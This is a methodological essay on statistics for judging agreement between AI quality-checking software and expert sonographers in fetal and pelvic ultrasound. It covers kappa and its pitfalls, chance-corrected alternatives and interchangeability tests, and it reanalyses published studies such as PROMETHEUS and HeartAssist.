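*Artificial Intelligence to Determine Correct Midsagittal Plane in Dynamic Transperineal Ultrasound* by García‐Mejido, Galán‐Paez and colleagues (2025) clearly shows the effect of a rare category. They tested a model on 30 pelvic floor ultrasound videos from women without pelvic floor disorders. An expert judged whether each video showed the correct plane and whether each of eight structures was properly visible. The model, a junior examiner and a senior examiner answered the same questions.

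The expert found the bladder wrongly shown in only one video. The senior examiner passed all 30, so the two agreed on 29 of 30, or 96.7%. The agreement expected by chance was also 29 of 30, which makes kappa 0. The article prints a dash instead, as it does whenever an examiner gave every video the same answer. AC1 would be 0.97. If the senior examiner had also failed that one video, kappa would have been 1.

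Readers can work back from the printed totals and kappas to the underlying counts. In at least six of the comparisons, the rater and the expert agreed on 27 of the 30 videos:

| Rater and item | Faulty videos according to the expert | Faulty videos both identified | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior examiner, bladder | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Junior examiner, pubic bone | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Senior examiner, pubic bone | 3 | 1 | 0.35 |
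| Model, rectum | 3 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Junior examiner, rectum | 3 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Senior examiner, whole plane | 11 or 12 | 10 | 0.79 |

García‐Mejido and colleagues conclude that the model agreed with the expert as well as or better than the two examiners did. On the main question, whether the plane was correct, the model and the junior examiner each had a kappa of 0.93 with the expert (one disagreement), and the senior examiner had 0.79 (three disagreements). The kappas differ mostly because of a handful of faulty videos, each of which has a large effect.

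The last row gives "11 or 12" because the article's numbers are slightly inconsistent. It reports that the expert, the model and both examiners each judged 19 planes correct. Two raters with the same total must disagree on an even number of planes, since each disagreement in one direction is offset by one in the other, but a kappa of 0.93 requires exactly one disagreement.

### Rebuilding a published table

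Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness and clinical impact of using deep learning for first-trimester fetal ultrasound*, compared an AI quality check with the consensus of two experts on images from four first-trimester planes. For 637 images of the nuchal plane, which shows the fluid at the back of the neck, the AI called 596 standard and 41 nonstandard. The experts called 600 standard and 37 nonstandard. The paper gives a kappa of 0.892 but not the four cells, which the totals are enough to recover:

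1. With these totals, two unrelated raters would disagree on 11.5% of images.
2. A kappa of 0.892 means that the observed disagreement is 10.8% of that, or about 1.2% of the images. This comes to 7.9, so there were about 8 disagreements.
3. The AI rejected four more images than the experts, so it must have been alone in rejecting 6 and alone in accepting 2.

| | Experts: standard | Experts: nonstandard | Total |
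|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: standard** | 594 | 2 | 596 |
| **AI: nonstandard** | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| **Total** | 600 | 37 | 637 |

Kappa for this table is 0.891, close to the printed value. Positive agreement is 99.3% and negative agreement is 89.7%, so the AI and the experts rejected nearly the same images. This would be an excellent result for a quality check.

However, Cao and colleagues also report that the AI's accuracy against the same experts was 88.4% on the 388 nuchal images from the first round of testing and 93.2% on the 249 from the second. Together these figures imply about 62 disagreements instead of 8. With the same row and column totals, 62 disagreements would give a kappa of 0.15, and the AI and the experts would have agreed on rejecting only 8 images.

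The two sets of figures cannot both describe the same verdicts. Either one set is wrong, or the accuracy refers to something other than the standard-or-nonstandard decision. The figures for the other three planes conflict in a similar way. Publishing the four cells of the two-by-two table for each plane would have resolved the conflict and taken less space than the kappas and their intervals.

### What a narrow set of disagreements can support

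HeartAssist is commercial software that checks whether images of the fetal heart are adequate. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligent algorithm (Heartassist™) to automatically assess the quality* (Pietrolucci, Maqina and colleagues, 2023) compared it with one expert on four heart views from 120 women. Kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, and was 0.827 for the four-chamber view (95% interval 0.662 to 0.992).

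That combination is consistent with about four disagreements. For example, the software and the expert might both have accepted 105 images, both rejected 11, and each rejected 2 that the other accepted. One more disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.04. The interval is wide because more than 87% of the images were adequate, which left few rejections to compare.

Even this interval is rough. The University of York notes suggest using the standard formula only with more than five disagreements, but the HeartAssist figures imply three or four per view. For the view of the three vessels and windpipe, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.015, above kappa's maximum of 1, whereas the published limit is 0.999.

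The formula for kappa's confidence interval fails when agreement is perfect, because it gives an interval of zero width. In a study in Peru, *No sonographer, no radiologist* (Arroyo, Marini and colleagues, 2022), an operator with eight hours of training recorded blind sweeps of the abdomen. Software then used the recordings to determine whether the fetus was head-down and where the placenta lay. It matched a specialist's reading of fetal presentation every time, for a kappa of 1.

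The study's 76.7% agreement on placental location corresponds to 23 of 30 women. If the result for presentation comes from the same 30, the 95% interval for percent agreement runs from 89% to 100%. These women had their scans in the third trimester, when most fetuses are head-down. If only two of the 30 fetuses were not, missing one of them would have lowered kappa from 1 to 0.65, and missing both would have lowered it to 0.

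### Near misses between similar planes

Ordinary kappa treats all wrong answers alike. An AI that mistakes a transventricular plane for the neighbouring transthalamic one has made a smaller error than an AI that mistakes it for an abdomen. Weighted kappa takes this into account by giving each kind of disagreement a weight, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst:

weighted κ = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance).

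Suppose an AI and an assessor label the same 100 images, and each labels 40 as transventricular, 30 as transthalamic and 30 as abdominal. They agree on 84 images. A disagreement between the two head planes has a weight of 0.5, and a disagreement between a head plane and the abdominal plane has a weight of 1. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is 0.54.

| The 16 disagreements | Percent agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
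|---|---|---|---|
| All between the two head planes | 84% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| All between transventricular and abdominal | 84% | 0.76 | 0.70 |

A weakness of weighted kappa is that someone has to choose the weights. The University of York notes give an example in which a general practitioner and a health visitor rated the health of 366 people on a four-point scale. Kappa is 0.13 without weights, 0.23 if the weight grows in proportion to the distance between the ratings, and 0.35 if it grows with the square of the distance. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to choose the weights, but according to the notes, most people probably use whatever their software supplies. A study of fetal planes should set the weights before anyone sees the data, and should justify them by how a mix-up would affect the patient. Confusing the two head planes should carry little weight if the image is for measuring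 head circumference, but more if it is for measuring the ventricle.

Merging similar categories can also raise kappa. In the Peruvian study, kappa for placental location was 0.59. The reported sensitivity of 87.5% and specificity of 85.7% for a placenta at the front of the womb are consistent with 26 correct answers out of 30 on whether the placenta was at the front. Kappa for that two-category question is 0.73. Researchers who merge the transventricular and transthalamic planes into "brain" will usually see a similar rise, so they should report when they decided to merge them.

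### Several assessors and missing readings

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a panel. For Fleiss' kappa, observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on an image, averaged over all images. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the panel's ratings.

Suppose three assessors judge 100 images. All three accept 70, two accept another 10, one accepts another 10, and none accepts the last 10. Every pair of assessors agrees on the 80 unanimous images, and one pair in three agrees on the 20 split images, so the observed agreement is 86.7%. The assessors accepted 80% of images overall, which makes chance agreement 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Fleiss' kappa is (0.867 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.58.

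A single figure for a panel can hide one unusual member. *Pitfalls in the use of kappa when interpreting agreement between multiple raters* (2014) found that a generalised kappa came close to the average of the kappas for individual pairs, but could mask the extreme ones. If two sonographers have a kappa of 0.8 with each other and 0.4 with a third, the panel's kappa will be about 0.53, which matches none of the pairs. A panel of three has only three pairwise values, so it is easy to report them as well.

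Fleiss' kappa in its usual form needs the same number of readings for every image. Krippendorff's alpha does not, so it suits studies in which assessors skip images or share them out. It is defined as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement).

The calculation includes every image with at least two readings. Observed disagreement is the disagreement between readings of the same image, and expected disagreement is the disagreement expected between two readings drawn at random from the whole study.

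Suppose three assessors read 60 images and two of them read another 40. Among the first 60, all three accept 48, all three reject 6, and two accept the other 6. Among the 40, both accept 32, both reject 4, and they differ on 4. Of the 260 readings, 224 are acceptances. The observed disagreement is 7.7%, the expected disagreement is 24.0%, and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.68. Fleiss' kappa on the 60 complete images alone would be 0.71, but it would leave out the other 80 readings.

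Alpha can also use weights, as weighted kappa does. It falls in much the same way as kappa when one category is far more common than the others. It cannot correct for readings that are missing for a reason. If assessors skip the blurred images, the remaining ones are easier and alpha will be too high.

### "Almost perfect" and other labels

Many papers translate kappa into words. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch, who published it in 1977 and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Other authors have since changed the wording:

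| Kappa | Landis and Koch | University of York | García‐Mejido and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Very good | Strong |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good | Good | Moderate to strong |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair |
| 0–0.20 | Slight | Poor | Poor | Poor |

No clinical evidence shows that patients do worse when agreement falls below a boundary such as 0.80. Whether a value is good enough depends on how the verdict will be used and on how well specialists agree with each other on the same images.

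Prevalence makes the labels even less meaningful. Agreement between the two raters who are each right 95% of the time would be "almost perfect" in a study with equal numbers of good and bad images, but only "fair" in a department where 97% of images are good. In the HeartAssist study, agreement on the four-chamber view is labelled "almost perfect", but the confidence interval extends well into the "substantial" range.

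The scale was also made for kappa alone. If researchers apply it to AC1 as well, they can move up two grades by switching formulas. Study B, for example, is "moderate" by its kappa of 0.44 and would be "almost perfect" by its AC1 of 0.88. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a widely cited study of personality disorders co-authored by Gwet, applied the scale's labels to AC1, and many others followed. Vach and Gerke call this inappropriate, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

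### McNemar's test, correlation and p-values

A McNemar test compares the number of images that only the AI accepted with the number that only the assessor accepted. A small p-value means that one of them is probably more lenient. If the two numbers are equal, the result is non-significant however many disagreements there are, so a non-significant result is not evidence of agreement, although some studies treat it as such. For example, if the AI and the assessor each rejected 50 of 100 images, with no overlap, they would disagree about every image and the p-value would be 1.

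This happened on a small scale in the pelvic-floor study. The junior examiner rejected two views of the bladder that the expert had passed, and passed the one that the expert had rejected. The McNemar p-value was 1.0 and kappa was −0.05.

Cao and colleagues also cite non-significant McNemar tests as evidence that the AI is close to the experts. For the rebuilt nuchal table, with disagreements of 6 and 2, an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.29. If there were really 62 disagreements, almost eight times as many, the same totals would split them 33 and 29, and the result would look more reassuring, with p = 0.70.

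A significant result does not mean that agreement is poor either. If an AI and an assessor disagreed on 100 of 10,000 images, with one stricter on 70 and the other stricter on 30, they would agree on 99% of images and p would be below 0.001. The test is useful for detecting a difference in strictness, and researchers should report it for that purpose.

Correlation has a different weakness. It shows whether two raters put the images in the same order, so it misses a constant difference in strictness. If a specialist scores images from 2 to 4 and an AI always gives one point less, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the two never give the same score. If a score of 3 is needed to pass, the AI will also fail every image that the specialist scored 3.

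The p-value reported with a kappa is weaker evidence of good agreement than it appears, because it only tests whether agreement is better than chance. That is a very low standard for trained people looking at the same picture. In the pelvic-floor study, the model's kappa for the rectum was 0.52 with p < 0.001, even though the model had missed one of the three faulty views and wrongly rejected two good ones.

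## Testing whether the AI could stand in for one of the experts

To judge how well an AI system agrees with a sonographer, researchers need to know how often two sonographers agree on the same images. They can have several experts label the images blind and then, without deciding which labels are correct, compare how often the AI agrees with an expert to how often the experts agree with one another.

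Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, recommend this design when no suitable reference standard exists. They describe four research groups that each tested a shorter spine MRI protocol in a different way. One group treated the standard protocol's findings as the truth. This usually exaggerates the new test's accuracy, because a new test often makes the same errors as the old one. Another group found kappas between the two protocols as low as 0.39 but did not report how consistent each reader was, so it was unclear whether the new protocol or the readers had caused the disagreement.

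### Equal skill, unequal scores

The two agreement rates have to be of the same kind. Suppose three experts and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question about every image, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Three reasonable ways of scoring them give three different results:

| Comparison | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | Both right (0.9 × 0.9) or both wrong (0.1 × 0.1) | 82.0% |
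| The AI with the experts' majority | The majority is right on 97.2% of images: 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 | 87.8% |
| An expert with a majority that includes that expert's vote | Everything except the 9% of images on which both colleagues vote the other way | 91.0% |

The AI and the three experts are equally accurate in this example, but comparing their agreement rates can suggest otherwise. The AI agrees with the expert majority 87.8% of the time, which looks better than the 82% agreement between two experts but worse than the 91% agreement between an expert and a majority that includes that expert's own vote. To reach 91%, the AI would have to be right on 93.4% of images. An AI that was right on only 83.9% would agree with the majority 82% of the time and would seem to match the experts.

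Researchers can compare the AI with the experts fairly in several ways. They can compare agreement across all AI–expert pairs with agreement across all expert–expert pairs, which is 82% for both. They can leave out one expert at a time and compare that expert and the AI with the remaining two. On images where those two agree, the AI and the excluded expert would each match them 89% of the time. Or they can replace one expert on the panel with the AI and count its vote, in which case it also scores 91%.

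*Automating quality control in cardiac magnetic resonance* (Cheung, Vimalesvaran and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI with one specialist at judging the quality of heart scans. Four specialists judged whether each clip was adequate, and the consensus was "inadequate" if at least two of them said so. The one specialist's quality grades predicted that consensus with an AUC of 0.93, and the AI did so with an AUC of 0.91. The comparison was uneven, because that specialist had cast one of the four votes. The AI had also learned from the same specialist's grades, which may have helped it. The gap of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence about which of them was better.

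### The interchangeability test

Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, turned the fair comparison into a formal test. For an AI and a panel of experts, the quantity of interest is

γ = expert–expert agreement − AI–expert agreement.

Before collecting data, the researchers define what counts as agreement and choose a margin, the largest γ they would tolerate. They conclude that the AI is interchangeable with an expert only if the whole confidence interval for γ lies below the margin. A small or noisy study will therefore usually fail to show interchangeability, whereas a test for a significant difference on the same data would usually find no difference, which would look reassuring.

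One of their examples shows why a high agreement rate is not enough. Semi-automated software and an expert measuring by hand gave the same heart valve size 87.6% of the time. The expert measured all 109 patients twice by hand and got the same size 94.5% of the time. Using the software interchangeably with the expert would add about 7 disagreements per 100 patients, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 12.2. The benchmark was one expert's consistency, which is usually stricter than agreement between two experts.

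With three experts and a yes-or-no question, each image can affect γ in only a few ways. The counts in this table are invented, for a study of 200 images:

| Experts | AI | Expert pairs that agree | AI–expert pairs that agree | Contribution to γ | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Gives the same answer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 130 |
| Unanimous | Gives the opposite answer | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | +1 | 16 |
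| Split two to one | Sides with the two | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | −1/3 | 36 |
| Split two to one | Sides with the one | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 18 |

The experts agree with one another 82% of the time and the AI agrees with them 80% of the time, so γ is 2 percentage points. Contradicting a unanimous panel raises γ three times as much as siding with the majority of a split panel lowers it.

The standard error of γ is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by the square root of the number of images, which is 0.316/√200, or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points. If the margin is 5 points, the study has not shown that the AI is interchangeable. With 2,000 images in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.6 to 3.4 points. The AI would then agree with the experts slightly but demonstrably less than they agree with each other, and it would pass. (Both intervals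 assume independent images.)

A 5-point margin can allow an AI that makes many more errors than an expert. If experts are right on 90% of images and errors are independent, two experts agree 82% of the time. An AI that agrees with them 77% of the time is then right on about 84% of images, so it makes about 16 errors per 100 images, compared with 10 for an expert.

Omoumi and Obuchowski add that the disagreements should be similar in kind as well as in frequency. An AI that sometimes calls a head an abdomen could not stand in for sonographers who only mix up neighbouring head planes, even if the agreement rates matched. They also want interchangeability shown for every type of information the standard method provides, so an AI would have to pass separate tests for naming planes and judging their quality.

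### Williams' index

An older measure divides the two agreement rates instead of subtracting them:

Williams' index = average AI–expert agreement / average expert–expert agreement.

In the 200-image example, the ratio is 0.80/0.82, or 0.98. Bouix, Martin-Fernandez and colleagues (2007) explain in *On Evaluating Brain Tissue Classifiers without a Ground Truth* that a value above 1 means a rater agrees with the others at least as well as they agree among themselves.

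The ratio treats all experts alike, and its meaning depends on how often they agree. If experts agree 95% of the time, an index of 0.95 means that the AI disagrees with them on 9.75% of images, almost twice as often as they disagree with each other. If experts agree only 60% of the time, the same index means that the AI disagrees with them on 43% of images, compared with 40% among the experts. A study that reports the index should also report the two agreement rates used to calculate it.

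Researchers sometimes ask instead how often the AI's answer falls within the range of the experts' answers, but the target for this test is easy to get wrong. In 1997, Chalana and Kim compared software with four experts at outlining the skull and abdomen in fetal ultrasound images. They expected software as good as the experts to fall within the range 80% of the time. Alberola-López, Martin-Fernandez and Ruiz-Alzola (2004) showed in *Comments on: A Methodology for Evaluation of Boundary Detection Algorithms on Medical Images* that the correct figure is 60%. Each image has five outlines, four by experts and one by the software. If all five are equally good, the software's outline is one of the two that lie furthest apart 40% of the time, and it falls within the experts' range the other 60%.

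The correction changed some verdicts. For the width of the fetal head, the software fell within the experts' range on 48.5% of images, with a confidence interval of 34% to 63%. Alberola-López and colleagues counted this as a pass because the interval is entirely below 80% but includes 60%. The pass is weak, since the interval also includes 40%. Under their rule, software passes unless there is evidence that it is worse, so it passes most easily in small studies. The interchangeability test instead requires evidence that the AI can stand in for an expert.

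### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for researchers who want to use large language models in place of people to label text and images. It compares the AI with each expert individually, and it works for fetal images as well:

1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each image, calculate the share of the remaining experts who agree with the AI, and the share who agree with the excluded expert.
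3. Count the images on which the AI does at least as well as the excluded expert, and those on which the expert does at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the AI's share of images is higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat for every expert, with a correction for running several tests.

The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the experts. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three experts, because with two there is no group left to compare anyone with. They found that 50 to 100 labelled items were usually enough.

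They also report the AI's share from step 3, averaged over the experts, as the "average advantage probability". This figure is easy to misread because it can be high even when the AI has no advantage. In the example with three experts and an AI who are all right 90% of the time, the AI does worse than the excluded expert only when all three experts agree on a different answer. This happens on 7.4% of images, so the AI's advantage probability is 93%.

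The allowance ε accounts for AI labels being cheaper than human ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for casual online workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. In the same example, with enough images, an allowance of 0.2 would pass an AI that was right on 70% of them, even though the experts are right on 90%. That may be acceptable when a researcher wants cheap labels for a large collection of text, but it is far too lenient for checking fetal scans. Calderon and colleagues also say that the choice of ε can take into account how serious mistakes would be, and that high-stakes fields can require the AI to beat more than half of the experts.

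The choice of ε strongly affects the result. Across their ten datasets, nearly every model passed nearly every time when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

In one of those datasets, six trained annotators had scored skin lesions for features that can indicate melanoma. All the models that could read images passed the test on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A single overall test would have hidden this difference, so a fetal study should test each plane, and preferably each quality criterion, separately.

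### Twelve experts, four per image

Having every expert label every image takes a lot of time, so larger studies divide the images among the experts. In a blinded study of SonoLyst, GE HealthCare's software for recognising fetal planes, four experts from a pool of 12 labelled each image.

This arrangement suits a pairwise comparison. Each image provides six expert–expert pairs and four AI–expert pairs, so both agreement rates come from the same images. A majority vote would be more awkward because four experts can split two against two. If each expert were right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they would tie on about 5% of images.

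The drawback is that any two experts have few images in common. If researchers assigned 1,000 images at random in this way, each expert would label about 333, but any two would share only about 91. Researchers could estimate the pooled agreement rates fairly precisely, but not the rate for a particular pair.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the alternative annotator test to such data. The original test's formulas don't require the same annotators to label every item, though Omar and colleagues write that the test does. In one of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, 13 people supplied an average of just over two labels per item. But unlike the new version, the original requires a record of who gave each label and, for its standard statistical test, at least 30 items labeled by each person.

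The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the images, picks three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the AI's and calculates alpha again. The AI passes if, in at least 95% of these rounds, disagreement (1 − alpha) is less than 10% higher with the AI's label included than with three human labels.

In simulations with 200 items and four categories, an AI that was more accurate than the human labellers passed the test 98% of the time, and a less accurate one passed less than 5% of the time. Yes-or-no questions need more items. Omar and colleagues also checked the test on photographs of everyday objects, where the right answers are known. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

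Because the test ignores who gave each label, it compares the AI with a typical member of the pool. If eight of 12 sonographers were lenient about magnification and four were strict, an AI that followed the lenient group could pass while regularly contradicting the other four. The original test would show which experts the AI lost to.

### "On par" with clinicians

In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a model that outlines the structures in an image and explains its quality score, for instance by identifying poor symmetry or magnification. They recorded 122 third-trimester growth scans at two Danish hospitals and tested the model on 100 of them. For each one, the model picked its best frame of the head, abdomen and femur, and the researchers paired these frames with the images the clinician had saved.

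A total of 36 sonographers and fetal medicine specialists compared the 300 pairs, with 8 to 12 usually taking part on any one day. The blinding was careful. The researchers removed the calipers from the clinicians' images, matched the colour tones, and had each hospital's experts rate the other hospital's scans. The experts called the two images equal in 52.6% of votes, preferred the clinician's in 24.5% and preferred the model's in 22.8%. They also judged whether each image met the ISUOG criteria:

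| Plane | Votes that the model's image met the criteria | Votes that the clinician's image met the criteria | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Femur | 55% | 63% | 0.0007 |
| Abdomen | 40% | 35% | 0.018 |
| Head (transthalamic) | 20% | 23% | 0.080 |

Bashir and colleagues conclude that the model assessed plane quality on par with clinicians, because the experts' preferences did not differ significantly for any plane. But the study set no margin for what counts as on par, and the results are compatible with real differences. For the head plane, the experts preferred the clinicians' images by 8 percentage points, counting ties as half a vote for each side. If the 100 recordings are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 15 points.

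The difference was still not significant, because the researchers had lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017 to allow for testing three planes. That correction is sensible when a study is trying to prove a difference, but it makes it easier to conclude that two methods are equally good. Even at the lower threshold, the clinicians' femur images met the criteria significantly more often.

The comparison also lacks a human baseline, because no second clinician picked frames from the same recordings. If experts had called two clinicians' choices equal in 50% of votes, the model's 52.6% would be about as good, but if they had done so in 80%, it would be much worse. Obstetricians and trainees who were not ultrasound experts performed 22 of the 100 scans, so the model was not compared only with experts. The model also chose from footage that a person had acquired, so the study tested whether it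 could stand in for someone choosing a frame, but not for someone scanning.

### How the wrong AI can pass

A program that accepts every image can pass these tests. Suppose 90% of images are acceptable, and each expert correctly judges 90% of the acceptable images and 90% of the unacceptable ones. Two experts then agree with each other 82% of the time. The program also agrees with each expert 82% of the time, because each expert accepts 82% of the images. So γ is 0, Williams' index is 1, and the program passes the alternative annotator test at the allowance for experts.

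Something similar happened in one of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used. Human raters gave summaries the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. Only one model passed on consistency, and it was also the only one that gave the top mark nearly every time. Across the whole dataset, its ratings correlated at just 0.12 with the human ratings.

Chance-corrected measures show that the accept-everything program is a poor substitute for an expert. The three experts' Krippendorff's alpha is 0.39, but it drops to 0.15 if the program replaces one of them, far below the 0.33 that the AltRA-Test would allow. The difference is even clearer in negative agreement, which is 50% between two experts and zero between the program and any expert. Calderon and colleagues suggest another remedy, giving rare answers more weight.

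These tests are also easier to pass when the experts are less accurate. If experts are right only 75% of the time, they agree with each other on 62.5% of images, and an AI that is right 65% of the time can pass with a 5-point margin. If experts are right 90% of the time, the AI must be right about 84% of the time to pass with the same margin. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators to make an AI look good. They want every study to report how well its annotators agree, and to use an allowance below 0.1 when agreement is low.

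The AltRA-Test does the opposite, since its margin grows as human agreement falls. Omar and colleagues found that an AI answering at random began to pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. That cutoff excludes meaningless labels but still allows mediocre ones. For fetal images, researchers can also compare their experts' agreement with the usual rate among trained sonographers, which is about 75% to 85% of verdicts on whole images. If a study's experts agree much less than that, the images may be unusually hard or the experts unusually weak, and the researchers should find out which before comparing the experts with an AI.

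### How a better AI can fail

If errors are independent, a more accurate AI agrees with the experts more often. A perfect AI would agree with each 90% accurate expert 90% of the time, while two such experts would agree with each other 82% of the time. This AI would pass the interchangeability test, which checks only for a loss of agreement. It would fail an equivalence test, which requires the two rates to be close whichever is higher. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend equivalence tests only for studies meant to preserve the variety of human opinion, which is rarely the aim when checking scan quality.

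The more serious problem arises when experts share an error. Suppose a fifth of the images are femurs with too little magnification, and the experts have all learned to accept them, which they do 90% of the time. On the other images they are right 95% of the time. They would then agree with one another on 88.8% of all images but be right on only 78%. A perfect AI would agree with each expert only when that expert was right, which is 78% of the time, so γ would be almost 11 points and the AI would fail, while an AI that had learned the experts' error would pass.

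Calderon and colleagues prove that the alternative annotator test gives its highest possible score to an AI that always copies the experts' majority vote, whether or not the majority is right. Bouix and colleagues met the same limitation when they compared 11 programs for labelling brain tissue. Judging the programs by how well they agreed with one another gave much the same results as judging them against human experts, but it could not reveal some information in the experts' tracings that the programs had missed.

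Researchers can look for errors shared by the panel's experts in the images on which the AI contradicted a unanimous panel. There were 16 such images among the 200 in the invented study. Experts from another hospital could judge them blind, mixed in with images on which the panel and the AI had agreed. If the new experts mostly agree with the panel, the AI was probably wrong. If they often agree with the AI, the original panel may have shared a habit, and researchers would need to re-examine the AI's failure.

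## When each operator contributes only a few scans

The confidence intervals so far assume independent images, but a sonographer who struggles to show the spine in one fetus will probably struggle with the next one too. Many studies of AI-assisted scanning recruit dozens of operators and collect two or three scans from each. With that data, we can describe the group fairly well but learn very little about any one operator.

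### The PROMETHEUS trial

*Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)* (Day, Matthew and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance. On each study day, two sonographers and up to three pregnant women came to a London teaching hospital. Both sonographers scanned every woman, one using the AI and the other scanning in the usual way, with the roles assigned at random beforehand. The trial's ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help improve fetal ultrasound scanning* (2022), gives a target of 87 women, three for each of 29 pairs of sonographers. In the end, 58 sonographers took part and 78 women had both scans, an average of 2.7 women per sonographer.

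The main outcome was the detection of heart defects, which 26 of the fetuses had. AI-assisted sonographers detected 21 of these cases, and unassisted sonographers detected 20. Day and colleagues concluded that AI assistance was not inferior, but they had allowed a margin of 25 percentage points. They warn that the trial could have missed smaller differences that matter to patients.

The trial also compared the saved images. Sonographers scanning by hand saved one image for each of 13 planes. The AI saved images continuously, then offered one per plane with eight alternatives. Two fetal medicine experts judged each image without knowing which method had produced it. An image was "clinically acceptable" if it was good enough to assess the relevant signs of the 11 conditions in the English screening programme. If the experts disagreed, a research sonographer cast the deciding vote.

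The published article calls the image results "mixed" and gives no rates by plane. Those appear only in the preprint, which Day, Matthew and colleagues (2024) released under the same title:

| Plane | Acceptable by hand | Acceptable with AI | Acceptable with AI and later quality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Femur | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Abdomen | 91% | 75% | 81% |
| Head, transventricular | 93% | 76% | 79% |
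| Head, transcerebellar | 81% | 61% | 81% |
| Facial profile | 70% | 64% | 72% |
| Heart, four chambers | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Heart, left outflow tract | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Kidneys | 81% | 51% | 57% |
| Spine from the side (sagittal) | 79% | 42% | 39% |
| Spine from behind (coronal) | 55% | 15% | 57% |

These rates come from 67 women, because technical failures affected the saved images or reports of the other 11. The heart percentages are consistent with a sample of 43 women, perhaps because the analysis left out fetuses with heart defects.

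During the trial, the manual images did better on every plane in the table. Day and colleagues suspected that the AI had saved good images but offered the wrong ones. They later ran all the saved images through a new model that scores quality, and an experienced research sonographer picked the best of nine candidates. The rate for the coronal spine rose from 15% to 57%, while the rates for the sagittal spine and the left outflow tract fell slightly. The new model may not account for all the gains, because 29 sonographers with 15 minutes of training chose the images during the trial, whereas one experienced sonographer chose them all afterwards.

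The preprint compared the methods with McNemar tests on each woman's pair of images. These tests treat the women as independent, although up to three women shared the same two sonographers. The published article adds regression models with the sonographers' experience and profession, neither of which was significantly associated with the outcomes. But the models did not include the operator's identity, and two doctors with four years' experience can still scan very differently.

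Sonographers scanning by hand wrongly referred four of the 52 fetuses without heart defects, while those using AI referred none. The preprint gives p = 0.046 for this difference, but an exact McNemar test on the same counts gives 0.125. No sonographer scanned more than three women, so the four false alarms could have come from as few as two sonographers. The apparent advantage of AI could therefore depend on which two people happened to be assigned to scan those women by hand.

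### What a few scans show about one operator

Suppose an AI system and an assessor each give one verdict per scan, and they agree on all three scans by one operator. The observed agreement is 100%, but even if they agreed on that operator's scans only half the time, they would agree on all three in one study out of eight.

The *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval makes this precise. If the true agreement is p, the chance of n agreements in a row is pⁿ. The lower 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

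lower limit = 0.025^(1/n).

| Scans, all in agreement | Exact 95% lower limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 72 | 95% |

An operator needs 72 scans without a disagreement before the data rule out a true agreement below 95%. One disagreement widens the interval considerably. With agreement on 9 of 10 scans, it runs from 55% to almost 100%.

For perfect agreement, Wilson's method puts the lower limit somewhat higher, at 44% for 3 scans, 72% for 10 and 89% for 30. The exact method is more cautious because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true value. The textbook standard-error formula fails for a perfect score, as it does for kappa.

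Comparing operators with one another is harder still. Suppose 20 operators all have a true agreement of 90%, and each does 10 scans. Chance alone would produce roughly these scores:

| Score | Expected number of operators |
|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 7.0 |
| 9 out of 10 | 7.7 |
| 8 out of 10 | 3.9 |
| 7 out of 10 or less | 1.4 |

A league table would show seven operators at 100% and one or two at 70% or below, although all 20 are equally good. A manager who retrained everyone scoring 70% or below would retrain at least one operator in 77% of such studies. Even if each operator contributed 30 scans, the minimum in the Oxford audit, one or two of the 20 would score 80% or less.

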